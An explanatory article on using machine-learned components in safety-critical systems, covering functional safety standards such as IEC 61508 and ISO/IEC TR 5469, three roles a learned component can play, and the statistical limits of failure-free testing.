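# Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems as a Safety Function, a Component of a Safety Architecture, or a Substitute for a Human Operator

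## Safety functions, safety integrity and what machine learning changes

Safety-critical systems, such as railway signals, aircraft flight controls, chemical plants and industrial robots, are systems whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers have traditionally built the protective parts of these systems from simple logic written out in full. With machine learning, an algorithm fits a component's behaviour to example data instead of an engineer writing it out as rules. A learned component can have one of three roles in a safety-related system. It can be the function that prevents the harm, be one part of an arrangement whose other parts limit the effects of its errors, or take over the judgement of a human operator. What an engineer has to prove depends heavily on the role, but the terms used in the proof are the same for all three and come from a branch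 of engineering called functional safety.

### A pressure vessel and its shutdown valve

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines functional safety as the safety that active systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts achieve when they respond to hazardous situations. The term excludes passive protection, such as a thick vessel wall.

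A vessel holds flammable gas under pressure. The vessel and its pipework are the equipment under control, meaning the machine, vehicle or plant that can cause harm. The pressurised gas is the hazard, a potential source of harm. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its working range. Next to it, engineers install a separate chain of devices: a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a shutdown valve on the inlet. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) uses the same three devices as its example. The logic unit applies a one-line rule: if the pressure passes the limit, close the valve.

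That action is a safety function because it brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. The safe state here is a closed inlet, which stops the feed from raising the pressure further. A demand occurs each time the pressure passes the limit. The chain does nothing visible between demands, so a valve that has rusted open looks the same as a sound one until the next demand. The rusted valve is a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to act. If a sensor drifts upwards, the valve closes although the vessel is in no danger. Engineers call this a spurious trip, and its main effect in a process plant is lost production. The IEC definition in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* classes a failure that causes spurious operation as a "safe failure". The label suits a valve better than a vehicle, since a lorry that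 brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash.

### Safety integrity levels

How reliable the chain must be depends on the risk without it and the risk that society or the operator will tolerate. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, first appeared in 1998. Its current edition dates from 2010, and many industries have their own standards based on it. It divides the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two numerical scales, because a function that acts once in several years needs a different measure from one that works continuously.

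| Level | Probability of failure on demand (on average less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (one or more demands a year, or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands. The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by this probability, so one demand a year would lead to an uncontrolled overpressure once in 200 years on average. For failure rates measured per hour, 10⁻⁹ means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling relies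 on it. A vessel or a controller has a SIL requirement only through the functions it serves.

Random hardware failures and systematic faults can both keep the valve from closing. Random hardware failures, such as corrosion, wear and burnt-out circuits, affect single devices at unpredictable times. Engineers can estimate their rate from maintenance records and reduce their effect by fitting a second valve or testing more often. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, the design, the software or the maintenance instructions. If someone specified 21 bar for a vessel that can bear only 12, every copy of the controller would have the same fault, so a second controller would not help. Part 7 of IEC 61508, a catalogue of techniques reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), covers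 the remedies in separate annexes. One includes comparators and majority voting for random hardware failures, and another includes structured specifications, inspections and project management for systematic faults.

A failure probability captures systematic faults poorly, so a higher SIL brings stricter requirements for architecture, software, procedures and tools as well as a lower failure probability. For example, Part 3, which covers software, highly recommends computer-aided checking of error-prone programming features at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but not at lower levels.

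Lundteigen recounts that many safety engineers objected to programmable controllers in the 1980s. They argued that relay circuits were easier to understand and verify, and that a software fault could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer such objections. Under the standard, developers state exactly what the software must do, then check each stage of their work against that statement.

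These results go into an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Myklebust and colleagues compare it to arguing in a court of law. For the vessel, the top claim would be that the risk of a rupture is tolerable. The supporting claims would be that the analysis found every cause of overpressure, that the valve closes fast enough, and that it fails on fewer than one demand in 200, each backed by tests, calculations or records. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that such an argument holds only while the system works in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. This condition matters more for cameras than for valves.

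### What changes when a component is learned

A learned component has no written requirement in the usual sense, because the training data take its place. A colleague can check the one-line rule for the valve, but for a camera that has to detect people near a robot, the nearest thing to a rule is a large set of images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. If a box is missing or misplaced, the specification itself is wrong. The National Academies committee notes that no data set can contain every combination of camera image and laser scan, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the component will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples. The committee proposes specifying the data instead, by stating how many examples are required and along which dimensions they must vary, such as the size, colour and speed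 of other vehicles.

Learned components also make errors when nothing is broken. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the total error on a set of examples. That error rarely reaches zero, and even if it did, the component could still be wrong about the next image. The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the image-labelling benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. It calls the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone.

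The comparison is loose, because one figure is the rate of wrong labels per image and the other is the rate of failures of a subsystem. A figure of 0.05 would fall inside the SIL 1 band if read as a probability of failure on demand, but it could not support a SIL 1 claim, since one wrong label is not one missed demand and the level also requires the development discipline. The committee's practical conclusion that learned perception will keep making errors, and that the rest of the system has to allow for them, does not depend on the arithmetic.

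These errors fit neither of the older categories well. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, and every copy makes the same mistakes, so the errors are systematic. But reviewers cannot find them by reading the network, because the internals of a large network are too hard to understand. Engineers instead measure an error rate on test data, as they would for a batch of valves. It is hard to determine how much testing this requires, and *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how machine-learning subsystems can be verified and validated in safety-critical applications. Carmakers do have a standard for harm without malfunction, ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities.

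An error rate is also an average, so it can be low even when a system fails on a whole group of cases. Suppose a detector finds 99.5 percent of the people in a test set. If crouching people make up half a percent of those people, the detector may have missed every one of them. Standard training encourages this because it lowers total error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Training can also produce a system that relies on accidental cues. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence for bears. Performance can therefore be uneven across the operating domain, the range of places, weather, lighting, people and objects the system was designed for, in a way that has no equivalent in a valve with a known failure rate.

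The National Academies committee cites the same weakness in its finding that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. It proposes dividing the domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting and verifying an accuracy target for each. This would expose the problem with the crouching worker only if the scenarios included crouching people.

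Even good results in each scenario can go out of date when operating conditions change, which engineers call distribution shift. A vehicle may enter conditions that were rare in the data, or a component trained in a simulator may be used with real sensors. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients installs an imaging system trained at a university hospital. In one robot-grasping example, the success rate dropped drastically after changes to the scene or the shape of the gripper. Myklebust and colleagues also list more ordinary causes, such as a new camera with a different resolution or a change in the software that supplies the data. Inspection can reveal that a valve has aged, but a camera network still runs exactly as it did at delivery when fog makes its outputs less accurate. The system could be designed to stop operating outside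 its domain, but the component that detects fog is often learned too and can also make errors.

Many learned components attach a probability to each answer. A designer can use it to let the vehicle proceed when the probability is high and slow down when it is low, and the committee recommends this kind of hedging. It works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. When a component gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, that must be true 99 times in 100. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble the inputs the component receives after deployment, so the probabilities can become wrong when those inputs shift.

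Unfamiliar objects are harder still. A classifier learns the features that separate the classes it knows, so a new object that differs in some other respect can be classified as a familiar one. In one deliberate attack, pixel changes too small for the eye to notice caused AlexNet, a well-known image network, to classify a school bus as an ostrich. The committee would give every learned component a separate novelty detector, but it concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether the novelties used in testing resemble those that will occur in use.

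When something new does turn up, engineers have to collect examples of it and retrain the model. A programmer who changes the pressure limit in ordinary code can trace every line that uses it, but retraining on new images adjusts parameters that the model also uses for old ones. A model that has learned to recognise electric scooters may therefore have become worse at recognising wheelchairs, and engineers cannot tell from the parameters where to look. The earlier test results are for the earlier model, so Myklebust and colleagues pair retraining with renewed testing. A component in a changing environment needs updates to stay safe, even though each update weakens the evidence for its safety.

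### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 came out two years before deep learning's breakthrough in computer vision, and accounts of its position on artificial intelligence differ. Lundteigen writes that it "does not permit" AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that Part 3 rates AI "not recommended" above SIL 1, which is weaker than a ban, and neither recommends it nor advises against it at SIL 1. The blog post follows the grading level by level and is the better guide to the standard's entry on AI.

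The entry is also probably narrower than either account implies. Part 3 grades techniques for software architecture in a table, and Part 7 explains them. In the Indian reissue of the first edition, the techniques that refer to this table are ways of detecting faults or recovering from them, such as error-correcting codes, an independent monitoring computer and a return to an earlier sound state. The AI clause in the 2010 text of Part 7 belongs to the same group. Analog Devices quotes its statement that "supervisory actions may be supported by artificial intelligence (AI) based systems". This context suggests that the "not recommended" entry concerns using AI to correct faults in a running system, and that the standard has no entry on learned software in general.

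The narrow reading of the entry on AI does little to help anyone hoping to build a learned safety function, because Lundteigen's reasons against AI come from a different table in Part 3. That table lists a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour as properties that safety software should have. All of these are difficult to achieve with a learned component. The National Academies committee likewise judged that the established safeguards against systematic software failures are generally incompatible with techniques that do not start from a specification.

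A third edition will address the subject explicitly, but only in part. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British page for comments on the draft, Part 1 applies to algorithms of "software technology class I", and to class II in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The classes sort AI software by how far established safety methods can deal with it, and the draft refers readers to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 for them. For class III, the draft scope mentions only that the hardware running the software can have a SIL, and it states no way for the algorithms themselves to get one.

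The new edition is not yet in force. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which lists the clarification on AI among the main changes. IEC gives the same closing date for Part 3, but its summary of changes does not mention AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. For now, an engineer who wants to use a learned component in a safety function has to justify it under the 2010 edition.

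## The three roles defined and told apart

A robot lifts crates inside a fenced cell, and a camera with a learned detector is used to detect people who enter. If the detector misses someone the robot is about to hit, whether that person is harmed depends on what else is in the cell. The three roles can therefore be defined by what else could prevent an injury when the detector's output is wrong.

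A learned component is a standalone safety function if nothing else in the function can prevent the harm. Here the controller stops the robot only when the detector reports a person. Every miss on a demand is a dangerous failure, even if the worker steps aside in time, because engineers cannot count that chance as part of the design.

The detector is a contained component if another assured element prevents the harm. For example, engineers could add a laser scanner with conventional logic that cuts the power when anything comes within reach of the arm, and use the detector only to slow the robot when people are further away. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot. This works only if the scanner does not depend on the camera and can stop the arm in time from full speed. If the scanner can stop the arm in time only when the robot is already moving slowly, the detector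 is still a standalone safety function, regardless of how the block diagram presents it.

The role can also differ from one hazard to the next. If the same camera is used to check whether the gripper has a firm hold on a crate, an error can cause the gripper to drop the crate on someone outside the fence, and the scanner does not prevent that.

Containment can also be partial. If people enter the cell by mistake once every two years and the site tolerates one collision in 2,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one entry in 1,000. If the scanner meets this limit alone, no one has to prove that the detector works. If the scanner fails on one entry in 100, the detector has to stop the robot in at least nine of every ten cases the scanner misses, and someone has to produce evidence that it does.

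A learned component is an operator substitute if it makes a judgement that a person used to make. Before the camera was installed, a worker looked through a window and restarted the robot once the cell was empty. If the detector now decides when to restart the robot, it has replaced the worker. What happens when the detector is wrong still depends on whether the scanner is there to keep the robot still. A substitute can therefore also be "standalone" or "contained", because those terms describe a component's place in the architecture.

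| | No other assured element prevents the harm | Another assured element prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No person did this job before | The detector alone stops the robot when someone enters | The detector slows the robot and the scanner stops it |
| A person used to make this judgement | The detector alone decides that the cell is empty and restarts the robot | The detector decides on the restart, but the scanner blocks it if someone is near the arm |

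The table needs its bottom row, even though the columns already show what a wrong output does, because the worker at the window did more than check for people. She might also have noticed a leaking hose, or a ladder that a colleague was about to climb. Nobody wrote these checks down, so they are missing from both the detector's training data and the hazard analysis unless someone asks what the worker did.

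### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The three roles are a working distinction, not a published classification. The nearest international counterpart is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations take such documents as a sign of how the profession views its own practice.

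TR 5469 covers three kinds of use: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It does not list replacing a human operator. The standalone detector belongs to the first kind. The AI in the second kind is the clearest case of a contained component. A design tool has none of the three roles defined here, because it is not running when the demand occurs.

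The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, sets out in full a finer scale of six usage levels. The last column below adds the nearest of the three roles for each level.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | Standalone safety function, or one of several redundant channels |
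| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions, for example for diagnosis | Depends on how far safety relies on the diagnosis |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | None |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | None |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Contained component |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect on it | Contained component |

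The difference between levels C and D is easy to underrate. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the pressure vessel's shutdown function fails on one demand in 200, and a conventional controller lets the pressure pass the limit once every ten years, an uncontrolled overpressure would occur once in 2,000 years on average. With the same shutdown function, a learned controller that runs the process closer to the limit might cause a demand every two years, which would reduce the average interval to 400 years.

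The technology classes form a second axis. Class I is AI technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. A single product can contain elements of several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A machine-learned element can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its fitted parameters, because they can then treat the result as ordinary engineering knowledge.

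TR 5469 combines the two axes in a grid. Class I technology can follow existing methods at every level, and Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, according to the grid, no suitable set of properties and methods was known when the report was published. Level D is the only level where existing concepts cover all three classes.

So a Class III network cannot be a standalone safety function under this scheme. On a strict reading, it cannot even control the pressure vessel behind a conventional shutdown valve, because it affects the demand rate, which puts it in level C. This seems stricter than necessary, because engineers could design the shutdown function for the highest demand rate the learned controller could cause. The safety claim would then not depend on how the controller actually behaves. That would arguably bring the controller close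 to level D, but engineers would have to justify that rate without relying on the network.

TR 5469 covers human supervision under a property called the level of automation. This property describes how independently of people a system works, and therefore how much of its behaviour an operator can still observe and influence. TR 5469 thus treats the loss of a human operator as a risk factor that can accompany any kind of use, which is consistent with treating substitution as a separate question.

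A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow TR 5469 and turn part of that report's guidance into requirements. BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1* proposes the specification on the grounds that existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. BSI describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 the guidance and Part 3 the examples.

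ISO/IEC's scope for Part 1 lists almost the same three uses, with verification added to the tasks of AI as a development tool. It still does not include replacing an operator. Users are to apply the document together with existing functional safety standards, so it would not let them bypass IEC 61508. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), a consultancy's notice of a webinar on 30 June, refers to a draft whose content may still change.

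### Autonomy and three kinds of safety claim

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the United Kingdom's nuclear regulator, separates the two questions more clearly. It treats a system's level of autonomy and its measures against failure as separate characteristics, and it proposes a scale for autonomy. Its examples from nuclear sites range from software that would only support an operator's decisions, to software that would take over simple tasks to reduce the operator's workload, to vehicles that would carry nuclear material around a site autonomously.

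A more autonomous system is not always more dangerous. A clean-up robot that works alone in a sealed, empty hall may be able to do little harm, whereas a program that only gives advice could lead a tired operator to open the wrong valve. Adelard therefore recommends that engineers consider the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

The measures against failure correspond to three alternative claims an engineer can make: that the system tolerates a failure of the AI, that other elements contain the failure, or that the benefit of the AI outweighs its risk. Each role tends to rest on a different claim.

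When other parts of a system are meant to contain a machine learning component's failures, the natural safety claim is that they will do so, and most of the evidence then concerns those parts, such as the scanner or the shutdown valve. Adelard includes both automated and human supervision among the possible safeguards, though it is much harder to show that a person will act reliably than that a valve will.

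A standalone safety function has no such safeguard by definition, so its designer has to claim that dangerous failures are rare enough to tolerate, and the evidence has to come from the learned component itself. The one exception is a machine that had no protection before. A detector that finds nine people in ten could reduce collisions tenfold, and its designer could argue from that benefit instead. That argument fails if workers come to trust the detector and enter the cell more often, because ten times as many entries would cancel the gain.

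The case for an operator substitute usually rests on a claim of benefit, because the substitute can be compared with the person it replaces. The benefit can be fewer mistakes or less danger to the person who did the work. Adelard's example of robots that enter areas too hazardous for people is of the second kind. But the new risk may fall on other people. A robot that spares a worker a dose of radiation might damage a container and expose others, and the benefit to the worker does not justify the risk to them. A claim of benefit can also be combined with containment, since a substitute can have a monitor too.

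### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

Any classification depends on an account of what the component does. Ladkin objects that the account in TR 5469 is wrong for adaptive control, in which a learned component continually adjusts the commands to a machine. In the wording he quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers questions. He accepts that this account fits some software well, such as a theorem prover that consults a separate procedure for arithmetic.

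His counterexample is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network in its flight control system was meant to let the pilot fly with normal control inputs after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. In the kind of adaptive control that Ladkin describes, the network receives the same sensor readings as the conventional control algorithm and modifies the commands to the actuators. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats.

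Ladkin finds no query in this loop and no input to the controller except the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. He concedes that both could be special cases of the model-plus-algorithm picture, but he considers the output irreconcilable with that picture because it is a command to the actuators rather than a prediction. He adds that the algorithm in his quotation resembles a software library with no safety role of its own, whereas the F-15's controller contains the neural network and can cause harm directly.

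Much of this does not apply to the published text. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the pair is a model and its parameters. Training produces the parameters, which contain the knowledge, and the model uses them to compute an output from the inputs. The F-15 network fits that description, since its fitted weights are the parameters and its output is the change to the commands. In both wordings, as Ladkin acknowledges, prediction is only an example of an output. He may have been quoting a draft, since *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems* (Ladkin, 2022) mentions a note he wrote in April 2021, well before the text was published.

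Ladkin's point about feedback is stronger. TR 5469 has a diagram of an AI system in three stages, from data through learning to output, with a note that it leaves out feedback loops. On the F-15, each command changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the next sensor reading. An error that is harmless in one cycle can grow over later ones, so a low error rate on separate test cases does not show that the aircraft will stay stable. Ladkin cites Nguyen and Jacklin, who in 2010 described the then-current approach as simulating the network's behaviour across the whole range of flight states with random sampling.

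Some adaptive controllers also keep learning in service. The network that NASA tested on an MD-11 airliner in the 1990s learned in flight. TR 5469 allows learning in service only at level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. A network that steers an airliner clearly affects safety unless something else limits it. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in behaviour would be safe. Ladkin is therefore right that TR 5469 does little for adaptive controllers, but the main reasons are feedback and continued learning rather than the model-plus-algorithm picture.

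The three roles can accommodate these aircraft. NASA began the MD-11 project after a 1989 accident in which the crew of a DC-10 lost all aerodynamic control and had to steer with engine thrust alone. On the MD-11, the pilots gave their usual commands and the network converted them into changes of thrust. The network replaced only one part of the crew's judgement, which makes it an operator substitute for that part. It would also be a contained component if another assured element limited its commands. Ladkin describes no such element, but he states that it would have to be between the controller and the actuators.

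### Three borderline cases

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Suppose it uses a learned detector to find that vehicle. The system is an operator substitute, because drivers used to judge the distance themselves. If the detector misses the vehicle, the car keeps its speed and something else has to brake. A separately assured emergency brake with its own sensor would make the detector a contained component for this hazard.

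Without that brake, only the driver is left. A driver who is supposed to watch the road is not an assured element until there is evidence that drivers in this situation notice the danger and react in time. Ladkin refers to at least two fatal crashes of cars under Tesla's Autopilot in which the system failed to recognise an obstacle, a crossing truck in one and a metal guardrail in the other, and the driver did not react. Two crashes are not enough to establish a failure rate, but they are reason enough not to assume that the driver is paying attention.

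The emergency brake also has to be switched on. In 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its classification of her kept changing in the five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking system in favour of its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. The Volvo system might not have saved her, but disabling it removed a safeguard that could have prevented a wrong output from causing harm.

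A camera that only warns the driver of a reversing lorry has none of the three roles if the risk was already acceptable without it. The driver still decides when to brake, so the camera does not replace anyone, and if it misses a pedestrian, the driver may see that person in the mirror. Under TR 5469, such a camera would be at level C, which includes techniques that add risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

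The classification changes if the safety argument relies on the warning. A site might stop sending out a colleague to guide reversing lorries because new cameras cover the blind spot. The camera has then replaced the colleague's judgement, and a pedestrian it misses has no other protection. TR 5469 includes non-technical measures among safety functions, so the whole chain of camera, buzzer and driver can count as a safety function. The driver does the braking but cannot correct for a missed warning. The camera is therefore both an operator substitute and, for detection, a standalone safety function, even though it controls nothing.

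Software that advises a control-room operator is the hardest of the three to classify. If it wrongly recommends opening a valve to raise the flow of gas into the pressure vessel, and the operator follows the advice, the conventional shutdown valve still closes the inlet at the pressure limit. The software is therefore a contained component for overpressure. But if it recommends bypassing the shutdown function because a sensor appears to be faulty, following the advice removes that protection, so only the operator's judgement can prevent wrong advice from leading to a rupture.

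Whether that judgement is still the operator's own depends on what the control room shows them and how long they have to act. An operator can check the recommendation if they have the raw pressure readings and several minutes. If they see only a green "bypass" button and have ten seconds, they can hardly do more than press it, and the software is effectively a substitute for the operator even though the job title is the same.

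## What failure-free testing can show about a learned component

A run of demands without a miss is the most direct evidence that a standalone detector works. Suppose engineers repeatedly send a dummy into the robot cell, in different places and postures, and the robot stops every time. The number of entries determines how small a failure probability they can claim.

### The 3/p rule

If the detector misses a fraction p of entries, it handles one entry correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent entries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want to claim that p is below some limit choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

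n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3.0, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is close to 3/p. If a component runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give a t of about 3/λ hours.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Test without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands | 29 demands |
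| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 299 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | about 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | about 3 million hours (340 years) |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | about 30 million hours (3,400 years) |

In each half of the table, the limits are the upper bounds of SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3. At one entry a minute, 2,995 entries take about 50 hours. Testing the hourly claims is practical only with many copies running at once. With 100 identical robots, the 34 years would fall to about four months.

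The 95 percent figure means that a detector at the limit, or worse, would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that p is below the limit with a probability of 95 percent. Good detectors can also fail the test. One that misses 1 entry in 200, half the limit of 1 in 100, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 entries without a miss. Even a detector that misses a tenth as many entries as the limit allows fails about one time in four.

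A single miss raises the requirement from 299 entries to 473, or from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the engineers stop at 299 entries with one miss, they can claim only that the detector misses fewer than about 1.6 percent of entries. They should decide before the test how many misses to allow. If they plan for 299 clean entries and extend the test to 473 only because a miss occurred, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

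The detector usually has to share the limit with other devices. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose treating the errors of a learned component like random hardware failures and giving them part of the budget for the safety integrity level (SIL). If the brakes and the controller use half of a limit of 0.01, the detector has to stay below 0.005, and showing this takes 598 clean entries. For continuous operation, they cite 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure corresponds to the strict end of its band and the SIL 4 figure to the lenient end, so the two are not directly comparable.

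### Four premises and how learned components break them

The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, the testers recognise every failure and the component stays the same. All four conditions are hard to meet with a learned component.

A failure rate describes a program in one environment, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, knew of no way to convert it into a rate for another. Mechanical engineers can avoid this problem by overloading a part, since a beam that bears twice its working load will also bear the working load. Software has no equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive stress. Suppose one entry in 50 is by someone crouching, and the detector misses all of these people. Its failure probability is then at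 least 0.02. A random sample of 299 real entries would almost certainly expose the fault, but no number of trials with a standing dummy would.

Testing on a realistic mix of entries can still miss failures in a rare group. The National Academies committee recommends setting a separate target for each scenario, which requires engineers to repeat the test for each one. With 20 scenarios and a failure probability limit of 0.01 in each, they need 5,980 failure-free trials instead of 299.

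Video frames from the same clip are not independent trials. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 300 frames of a person who crosses the cell in ten seconds, one more than the 299 trials the formula requires. But these frames show the same person in the same coat under the same light. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next, so the clip provides little more evidence than a single trial. It is more sensible to count each entry into the cell as one trial, in which case 299 such clips contain 89,700 frames. Even separate entries can be too alike if the testers record them all on one sunny afternoon.

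Testers also have to notice the failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that someone must check whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes longer than the program's normal running time. Checking is easy with a dummy, because the robot either stops or does not. With recorded street scenes, people or another program must first mark every pedestrian. If this check catches only 80 percent of the detector's misses, a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes 373 apparently clean trials instead of 299. If the checking program misses the same pedestrians as the detector, it records those misses as successes, and extra trials do not help.

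Retraining violates the remaining premise. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a program can become if a fix made after a failed test is bad. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Since retraining can change how a network responds to any input, on a strict reading the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. If a manufacturer updates a fleet of 100 robots every month, each version accumulates about 73,000 hours, a quarter of what the weakest hourly claim in the table requires.

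### The limits set out in 1993

Even if all four premises hold, some claims would take too long to test. Littlewood and Strigini discussed requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for systems on airliners. They did not consider the figure absurd, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs in 30 years. But the 3/p rule would require three billion hours of failure-free testing.

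They preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them with the test results. Unlike a confidence level, it gives a probability for what the component will do next. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that probability is one half for another 1,000 hours and one in ten for another 9,000.

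Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, came to the same conclusion in a different way. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. With 10,000 copies of the system on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Repairing the program after each failure and extrapolating from the falling failure rate does not help much. For one experimental program, they calculated that the last bug testers would have to remove would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

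They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes about 1.3 years of testing. The exception helps a protective function that acts rarely, provided testers can produce realistic demands quickly, but not flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It also explains why the upper half of the table looks so much easier than the lower half.

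Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, still cite both papers as showing that assurance based solely on testing is not feasible. That is right for hourly rates, but it seems too strong for a function that may fail on one demand in 100, because 299 trials are feasible and the four premises are the greater obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a lot of work but would not take centuries. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, its highest level, although Part 7 recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate in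 this way.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

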